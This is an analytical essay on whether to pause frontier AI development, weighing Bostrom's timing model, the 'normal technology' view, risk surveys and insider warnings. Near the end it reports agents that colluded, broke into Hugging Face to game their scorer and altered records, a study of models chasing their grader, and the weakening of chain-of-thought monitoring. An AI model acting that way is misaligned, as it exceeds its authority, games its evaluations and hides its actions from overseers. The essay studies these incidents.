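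President Trump mostly worries about a different risk of delay, losing the AI race. Days after Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown in September 2026, he said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also complained of "negative forces" predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump sees AI as central to competition with China, and that he and his allies dismiss the companies' fears as overblown or self-serving.

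Trump's main objection is to falling behind, so it would no longer apply if the United States and China slowed down equally. Bostrom's objection would remain, because patients in both countries would still be waiting for cures.

### How much depends on stronger models

A pause would leave existing models in use, so how much people would lose depends on what stronger models could do that existing ones cannot. AI's recent results in mathematics show how much a few years of progress can add. In September 2026, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Two months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, as Understanding AI reported in *An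 Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. If governments had permanently halted frontier training in March 2023, when GPT-4 was the best model available, both problems would probably still be unsolved.

A pause now would let researchers keep the models that produced these results. It is hard to say how many lives those models could save, because success in mathematics does not carry over easily to medicine. A computer can check a formal proof, but a new drug needs years of clinical trials.

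Scientists already notice this kind of bottleneck. In *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

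A stronger model that produced more hypotheses could add to the backlog, and spending money on laboratories and trials might do more good. But such a model might also be better at choosing which hypotheses to test, or run many of the experiments itself. The survey suggests scientists have a lot left to do with the AI they already have, but it does not measure how much they would miss without stronger models.

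Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass trials and then reach people around the world. The same obstacles would presumably slow the first cures from a superintelligence. This lag would not change the best launch date in the timing example, because it would follow a launch on any date, but it means that a launch would not immediately end the 170,000 deaths a day.

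The case for waiting gets much stronger if existing models can help people live longer. In the example, halving the death rate during a pause would double the best wait from three years to six. Bostrom accepts that it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years even without AGI. Most people alive now could then still expect to live to see the launch.

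One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom modelled safety research in detail but never estimated how likely a breakthrough in longevity medicine was. Bostrom replied that progress in the field had been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He saw this as another reason to delay any pause as long as possible, so that the best available AI could work on medicine during the pause.

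The complaint is a good one, because the answer could change the best delay from a few years to several decades. Today's models and narrow ones like AlphaFold can probably help a good deal with ordinary medicine during a pause. But nearly all of the 1,400 years depend on curing ageing, which may well require stronger AI.

### Children, descendants and consent

The mathematician Häggström finds Bostrom's argument appalling. In *Full speed ahead!*, he suggests asking ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He expects that most would refuse even 1 percent and find the question absurd. This is a guess, but it points to a real weakness in Bostrom's calculation. Many people have no wish to live for centuries but want their children to grow up and the world to carry on after them.

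Bostrom thinks the wishes of relatives who love each other roughly cancel out, because a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might accept an earlier one for hers. This reasoning covers only people who are already alive. On the view he examines, it would be no loss in itself if everyone became infertile, provided they lived happily until they died. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that almost any politician would call that a catastrophe. Bostrom answered that governments still behave more as if they cared about current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live, citing the debts they leave to later generations.

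Both can be right, since most people seem to care somewhat about future generations, though less than about people alive now. Another reader adapted Bostrom's model to test how much difference such moderate concern would make. If the initial risk is 20 percent and research removes 10 percent of it each year, people alive today do best with a launch after eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that to make humanity's future safer, they would wait about 11 years and still expect to live for 1,008. The method was crude, but the same sacrifice delayed the launch by at least four years in every case the reader tried. Bostrom's case for speed therefore depends on people caring very little about future generations.

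Philosophers still disagree about the person-affecting view. Parfit's non-identity problem counts against it, because the view seems to allow parents to create a child whose life is barely good when they could have had a different child with a wonderful life. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* notes that philosophers long considered this the most serious objection, but that a growing number now accept this implication and others have developed versions of the view that avoid it.

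Bostrom does not endorse the view as the whole truth about ethics. He told LessWrong readers that it might deserve a voice in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories share influence over a decision, and he writes in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström thinks this lets him make a reckless case for speed and then disown it when challenged. The criticism has some force, because the paper opens with the unqualified claim that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery, and a busy policymaker might read no further. The calculations are still useful to anyone who keeps their assumptions in mind.

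Other readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* questioned who would get the extra years. If only a few thousand billionaires could afford them, average life expectancy would barely change, and hardly anyone would have a selfish reason to accept the risk. AI could also leave people worse off than dead, for example if a small group used it to rule everyone else forever. Bostrom's main models leave out both possibilities, and including either would make launching superintelligence less attractive.

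The surgery comparison also faces an objection about consent, since a patient can refuse an operation. Häggström thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answers that a patient with the final say still needs to know the odds, and that calculating them does not determine who should choose. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, though not of a company that acts on it without asking anyone. But people dying of diseases that superintelligence might cure have not consented to a pause either, and a fair vote would have to count them.

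## The view that AI is an ordinary technology

Yudkowsky, Amodei and Bostrom disagree about what to do, but all three think superintelligence may come soon and would quickly transform the world. Some researchers and writers reject that premise and expect AI to change society over decades, much as electricity did. They think fear of superintelligence is already leading to bad decisions. They could still call the AI race a folly if they believe nobody can build superintelligence.

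The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" but still consider it important. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said, "We're not AI skeptics," and compared AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution.

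### From a better model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four steps by which AI moves from the laboratory into wider use. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the product's spread through society, which may require companies to reorganise and governments to change laws. Faster invention does not by itself speed up the other steps.

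For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners saved little by electrifying until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and then they had to hire and train workers differently.

AI is adopted most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. The company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to find sepsis that doctors had already found. Similarly, self-driving cars took over two decades because their developers could not safely learn from crashes, whereas the program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours because losing a game harms no one.

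AI should change software engineering quickly, since few regulations restrict programmers and AI is especially good at coding. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, divide an engineer's job into three parts: deciding what to build, writing it, and then testing it, delivering it and taking responsibility for it. AI has shortened the writing but left the other two parts largely unchanged.

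The best evidence that people are still a bottleneck comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. Narayanan and Kapoor report that AI agents increased the number of lines of code eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). These findings are weaker evidence that the bottleneck will last for decades, because 30 percent is a large gain for such a new tool, and the history of electricity suggests that more could follow once companies reorganise.

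AI's effect on jobs has also been modest so far. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that the number of American software engineers was still growing, but by about 3 percentage points a year less than it would have without AI. If that continued for ten years, there would be about a quarter fewer software engineering jobs than otherwise. New York asks companies to say whether AI contributed to their mass layoffs. By late May 2026, only one had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may have reasons not to say yes, although many executives seem happy to blame AI in public.

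Use of AI has grown faster than Narayanan and Kapoor seemed to expect. In September 2025 their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, published a guide to the essay which pointed out that ChatGPT's early growth had slowed. A year after reaching 100 million users, it had only about 200 million. By September 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*. The guide's main point still stands, since the number of users doesn't show how much they use AI or what for. For example, nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of its users tried one on a given day.

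### People with AI against AI alone

Slow adoption would matter less if an AI could outthink everyone and take what it wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that "superintelligence", as usually described, is a coherent idea, because they don't see intelligence as a single scale on which a machine could sit far above us. They focus instead on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have always gained by using tools. They therefore think an AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them.

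Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess, where a human working with a program can hardly improve on the program's moves. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander objected that there is no reason to expect evolution to have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends on training and tools as well as biology, so better AI would also improve what people can do.

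That reply works only if the people still contribute something, which the mathematical proofs of 2026 make harder to assume. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge, who guided the work, as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that mathematics is unusually like chess, and unlike running a company or fighting a war, because a computer can check each step and a failed attempt harms nobody. But AI research may be closer to mathematics than to business or war, since developers can test many ideas quickly on computers.

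The proofs do refute people who said that AI had stopped improving. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the historian Rutger Bregman (2026) says he used to believe such people, including the analyst Ed Zitron. He now trusts the experts who made alarming predictions because, he says, they have been right for ten years. Their record is more mixed. The AI as Normal Technology guide notes that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI in 2026 was "eerily accurate" about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, as Kokotajlo conceded. Someone could reasonably trust him about what models will soon be able to do but doubt him about how quickly they will change the world.

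In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) divides the case for imminent superintelligence into three claims: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and that these systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each claim concerns both the direction of change and its speed, so a sceptic can accept the direction but doubt the speed.

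In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers not to become more sceptical of their view if a breakthrough was announced the next day, because they had never predicted that capabilities would stall. This is consistent, but it makes the view hard to test in a laboratory. They accept, however, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if developers achieve recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that. By July 2026, Narayanan was saying that the framework held "unless and until" something like it caused a sudden break with the past.

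### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit what AI systems can do than depend on giving them the right goals. Engineers can restrict each system to the access its task requires, monitor it, and add circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. They also expect businesses to try a system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that such control is not enough without alignment. An AI that concealed its aims, as MIRI fears, would behave well on the small tasks.

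Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. The comparison also helps their opponents, because the 2 percent estimate was a good reason to prepare while it stood. Astronomers could also measure the asteroid's path from a safe distance, whereas MIRI thinks nobody could safely run the decisive test of a superintelligence.

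The break-in at Hugging Face also challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks materialise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer had adopted them, so slow adoption could not have prevented it. Ordinary precautions probably could have, which supports their faith in engineering but not their confidence that companies will take them. They point out that among self-driving car companies, careful Waymo beat more reckless rivals, partly because regulators revoked Cruise's licence. Regulators have no such licence to revoke from American AI laboratories, which do not need one to train a model.

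In a note of September 2026, Narayanan partly accepts this. He thinks that even if AI does every well-defined research task, people will still do the work that is hard to specify, and that this human bottleneck keeps them in control. He thinks control could break down in a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, and that this loop would be a better target for regulation than the amount of compute used in training. He is still far from wanting a pause, but on this point he is surprisingly close to Amodei.

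### Resilience instead of a halt

Resilience means being able to absorb a shock and recover from it. Governments and companies can, for example, counter AI-written phishing emails by improving spam filters and browsers, which work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They can guard against engineered diseases by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Many such measures would be useful even if Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about AI.

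The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, written in May 2026, opposes what it calls nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. It argues that nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because bombs require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equally good bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months. In its view, limits would therefore have to become steadily more intrusive. They would also leave a few companies in charge of AI, so one stolen model or hidden flaw could affect everybody.

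This view conflicts with that of people who fear superintelligence, because some policies that would help if one view is right would do harm if the other is. Releasing open models spreads power and gives defenders better tools, but nobody could recall a dangerous one. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously encouraging open models while staying ready to change course.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply less well to a pause than to rules that let only a few companies build powerful AI. A pause that bound every developer would not give the leaders a new monopoly, although inspectors would need considerable powers to enforce it. It could also allow more time to build resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have done little of this so far, and that the American government is bad at the patient, coordinated work involved. If hospitals and power companies need several years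 to secure their systems, they would benefit if new hacking tools arrived more slowly.

### Newport and Ball on the extinction story

The computer scientist Cal Newport is more dismissive of superintelligence and angrier with the companies in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (10 September 2026). He argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that making language models larger will not be enough. In his view, hoping that models will work out the rest themselves is a way to avoid technical details.

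But Newport also thinks belief in superintelligence makes companies reckless, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do. He blames this attitude for the Hugging Face attack, and compares OpenAI's experiment to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a highway in the hope that one will complete a navigation challenge. He expects more "cyber mayhem", not extinction, and wants governments to intervene against these companies while leaving other AI research alone.

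A reader of Newport's essay replied that the best models had scored no more than 2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning test, in early 2026 and had solved it by September. Another answered that such tests measure performance on contained problems. Both points are fair, but Newport's confidence that superintelligence is "many, many" innovations away is hard to justify when AI is helping to produce innovations. His case for intervention does not depend on that confidence, because it rests only on the damage that careless experiments have already done.

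The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, asks why so many journalists accepted the warnings of September 2026. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation set off the alarm, was a 27-year-old junior researcher. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent, and few reporters asked where the number came from. Ball thinks the industry has taught the public to see its engineers as geniuses whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, so even a warning about AI advertises its power. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) makes the related complaint that technology leaders present themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from what they build.

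Ball is right that building a technology doesn't make someone an expert on the end of the world. But the industry did not invent the fear that AI could cause it. Ball himself cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is older than OpenAI and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. A warning may be true even if companies profit from it. Its source is a reason to examine it carefully, but doesn't settle whether the arguments are sound.

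### What this camp expects people to regret

If the sceptics are right, some people in later generations may ask why investors spent so much trying to build superintelligence, rather than why nobody stopped it. People who call AI a bubble expect this regret, and slow adoption makes it more plausible. But investors can lose money on a technology that later proves extremely useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about inequality, job losses in particular occupations, surveillance, a weaker press and the concentration of power. They compare these to the harsh factories and crowded cities of the industrial revolution, which people caused by using machines for their own ends. Amber Sinha argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026) that talk of rogue AI and utopia draws attention away from problems the law could address. That may be so, but legislators can deal with more than one danger.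 American states introduced about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens.

The sceptics' most distinctive prediction is that people will regret the panic itself. Andrew Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, calls anxiety about AI rational but the extinction debate of September 2026 "absurd and irresponsible". Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of how fear can lead to bad laws. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalised distributing any bomb-making information on the internet. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

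In both cases the political system corrected much of the mistake. Congress narrowed the bomb bill before passing it, and courts and officials eventually rolled back the encryption rules. A mistaken pause on AI might be harder to correct. Encryption software already existed, so people could see what the rules were preventing them from using. After a pause, nobody could examine the models that developers had never trained, so it would be hard to show that they would have been safe.

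## How large the danger is and who recognised it

Much of the argument about pausing AI depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates from some well-known people. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance at 99.99 percent and Elon Musk at around 20 percent, while the AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks it is much lower than the chance of a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who said 10 to 20 percent, added that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

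People also attach these numbers to different events, so similar figures can describe very different levels of danger. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Amodei's 10 to 25 percent is the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which many people might survive. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent.

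### Surveys of AI researchers

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Random groups of them answered differently worded questions, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One group of 1,321 estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

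Another group of 661 estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10 percent. That is higher than the median for AI causing extinction in any way, which can't be right because losing control is only one of those ways. The difference probably comes from the wording, perhaps because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

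The wording of the questions affected the researchers' answers even more when they predicted progress. They gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, they gave a date of 2116, even though an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks.

About 15 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part. If worried people were more likely to reply, the results would exaggerate the field's concern. Selection can have a large effect. People who chose to attend a public event at Harvard, for example, gave a median of about 50 percent to nearly the same question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that the invitation did not mention risk, and that people who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5 percent. This is a good defence, but it is also a reason not to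 rely on the exact number, because researchers who had discussed the question a few times at most gave the same typical answer as everyone else.

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained that AI Impacts built its questions around existential risk. Grace points out that half of the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation before seeing any mention of extinction.

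For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked AI researchers in the summer of 2024 to name the one thing that most worried them, rather than to estimate probabilities. Only 3 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 percent. The survey had 4,260 respondents, more than AI Impacts' survey, but only about 4 percent of those invited took part.

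O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a "normal" technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. That conclusion may be right, but the two surveys are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 78 percent of the AI experts surveyed thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risk, and that the least concerned were the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Learning those ideas may have made some experts more concerned, or experts who were already concerned may have been more willing to learn them.

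### Forecasts from 2026

More recent estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period. It described two futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance at 2 percent in the slow future and 10 percent in the rapid one.

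Slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk by four-fifths. AI might progress slowly because it turns out to be hard to build, or because governments restrict it. In the second case, developers could still build dangerous systems if the restrictions failed.

The table compares these answers with those from a 2022 forecasting tournament, which included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

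| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through people's inability to control AI | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
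| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus fall in the middle. In March 2026 they put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at about 5 percent, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points of that, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and experts had four months and a financial or other incentive to share their best arguments. Neither side changed its mind much. Ideally, we could trust whichever group had the better record, and enough of the short-term questions have since been settled to check some of their predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters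 had given AI only a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so.

Across all 38 settled questions, however, the more worried experts were about as accurate as the other group, and people's accuracy had almost no relation to how much long-term risk they expected. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, and being right about a mathematics contest is a poor substitute for one.

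Another weakness is that most of these numbers already allow for the precautions people expect. Some of the 2026 forecasters gave lower estimates because they thought smaller disasters would lead governments to step in before a huge one occurred. Such a low estimate depends on governments acting, so it is not a sensible argument that they need not act.

Deciding whether to pause may not require a precise estimate of the risk. Suppose, in the simplified version of Bostrom's timing model, that research removes 20 percent of the remaining risk each year and that 0.75 percent of people die each year of other causes. Someone who cares only about people alive today should prefer some delay if launching superintelligence immediately would carry more than about a 3.6 percent risk of killing everyone. The threshold is about 0.5 percent for someone who also counts future generations and thinks humanity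 has a 0.1 percent chance each year of dying out in some other way.

Survey respondents were not asked about an immediate launch, so the comparison is rough, but a 5 percent risk would be enough to justify some delay on either view, and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent would not. The result also depends on how much safety research achieves. If research removed only 5 percent of the risk each year, the threshold for people who care only about the living would rise to 13 percent.

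### What the Hugging Face incident adds

The surveys and forecasts all predate the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which is the best evidence so far of how AI agents can go wrong in large numbers. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

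The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, and many had a task that an error in the test had made impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined in anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and some altered records of what they had done, though only on a small scale as far as METR could see.

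The incident is worrying because hundreds of agents cooperated, broke into another company and covered their tracks just to get a good score, which is a far more ordinary aim than taking over the world. Amodei's worry about a more capable group does not depend on that group having a grander motive. But OpenAI's training had not failed completely. Pachocki (2026) notes in *An Alien Mind* that the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, even as they broke other rules.

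The investigators had to leave a good deal unestablished. They lacked a small part of the agents' communications, and there was so much of the rest that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine earlier incidents during training or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI also had the right to remove confidential information, although METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report points out.

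One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. It does seem to have been a major warning shot, but the claim that it might be the last is a guess about how quickly AI will become able to do irreversible harm. The International AI Safety Report, published earlier in 2026, concluded that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control, and nothing in METR's account shows that these agents could have.

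### Models that aim to please the grader

A study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research suggests why agents might try so hard to score well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run. They trained each version to believe that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what they believed the grader wanted.

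If this holds generally, a model's good behavior in tests could partly reflect what it predicts will score well, and developers would learn less from the tests than they hope. But the study covered only one training run, which included no safety training, so it doesn't show how strong this tendency is in finished products.

Developers can also try to see what a model is thinking, and OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' chains of thought, the written reasoning they produce before acting. Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, are getting better at controlling what they write in it, and can do more without writing anything down. He hopes researchers can reverse some of this. He also reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models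 in the Hugging Face incident. It is hard to say whether that improvement matters more than the decline of one of the main ways of checking alignment.

### How fast AI is improving itself

The danger also depends on how much time people have to find and fix such problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. If AI research doubles in speed, a two-year safety project will finish when models are as capable as they would otherwise have been after four years.

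METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed lends some support to the claim in Amodei's September essay that AI was speeding up its own development. However, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

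In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). He may have been talking about newer models, or using the term loosely for any AI help with research. He also had a reason to make Google's methods sound advanced. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, though they are the company's own and may already be out of date.

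Anthropic may simply have gained more from AI than Google has, since the companies organise their research differently and started from different positions. But anyone trying to settle the matter has to compare an essay, an interview and a redacted assessment, which is a poor basis for policy. OpenAI said in September that it had achieved its goal of building an "automated research intern", according to Axios. An intern that makes researchers a little faster does not amount to an intelligence explosion. The companies' plans to go much further are a better reason for concern than any speed-up measured so far.

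### What insiders said

Later generations will have written evidence that the leaders of the AI race had heard of the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it did not commit them to the view that building AI quickly was a mistake.

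In his essay of 6 September 2026, Pachocki goes further and writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His reason is that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations, and he thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. In his view, the best argument for continuing to build smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence, for example to secure computer systems against other AIs.

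Pachocki says that OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He also stresses that he is not claiming that greatly accelerating AI research is the right collective choice, especially in the short term. Historians could cite this as a clear example of someone doubting the wisdom of a policy while helping to carry it out.

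When Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic two days later, Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly supported him. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Ball may be right that journalists gave Hubinger's risk estimate too much credit. But Hubinger's statement about the missing plan deserves more credit, because it was his job to know whether Anthropic had one.

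Anthropic had made a more general admission in its constitution for Claude (2026), which describes the values and character it wants the model to have. It wrote that a wiser and more coordinated civilization would probably be developing advanced AI quite differently, with more caution and less commercial pressure. It defends its own part in the race as a bet that it can do more good by taking part than by staying out.

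However, when AI Impacts asked 671 researchers in 2023 why people worried about future AI, 55 percent answered that the concern came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. A company leader who dismissed the danger that year could point to many experts who agreed. This excuse was much weaker by the autumn of 2026, because the people raising the alarm included the chief scientist of OpenAI and the head of Anthropic.

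### What the public thought

Most Americans were uneasy too. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reports that 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cites that poll and finds that negative views outnumber positive ones in all five surveys it compares.

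In 2023, by contrast, a YouGov poll found that 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing humanity's extinction, according to Roussel and colleagues. Concern has probably grown since, but the two polls can't show by how much because they asked about different things. A threat to human survival is a milder idea than extinction, so more people would probably say it concerned them.

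People can also be uneasy about AI without expecting a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Members of the public gave it a 35 percent chance, while the median expert gave it 62 percent. Many people may dislike AI for other reasons, such as its effect on jobs.

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. If the race is a folly, it is a folly for everyone it affects, so a historian who quoted only American polls would leave out most of those people, including many who were looking forward to what AI could do for them.

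### Why concern is not support for a pause

Tuchman's test requires that people at the time saw the policy as harmful, and the adapted version adds that they had good reasons. By September 2026 the race's speed met both conditions. Some of the best-informed people in the industry had said it was too fast and explained why, and they could point to an incident that supported their view. It is much less clear that they saw a need to stop. Amodei rejects a halt, Pachocki wants slowdowns until companies share safety standards, and *Pacing the Frontier* asks only for the means to slow down.

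In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, more researchers saw a serious risk of catastrophe than favoured slower AI progress. Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. When asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, only 5 percent chose "much slower" and 30 percent "somewhat slower", while 39 percent wanted faster progress.

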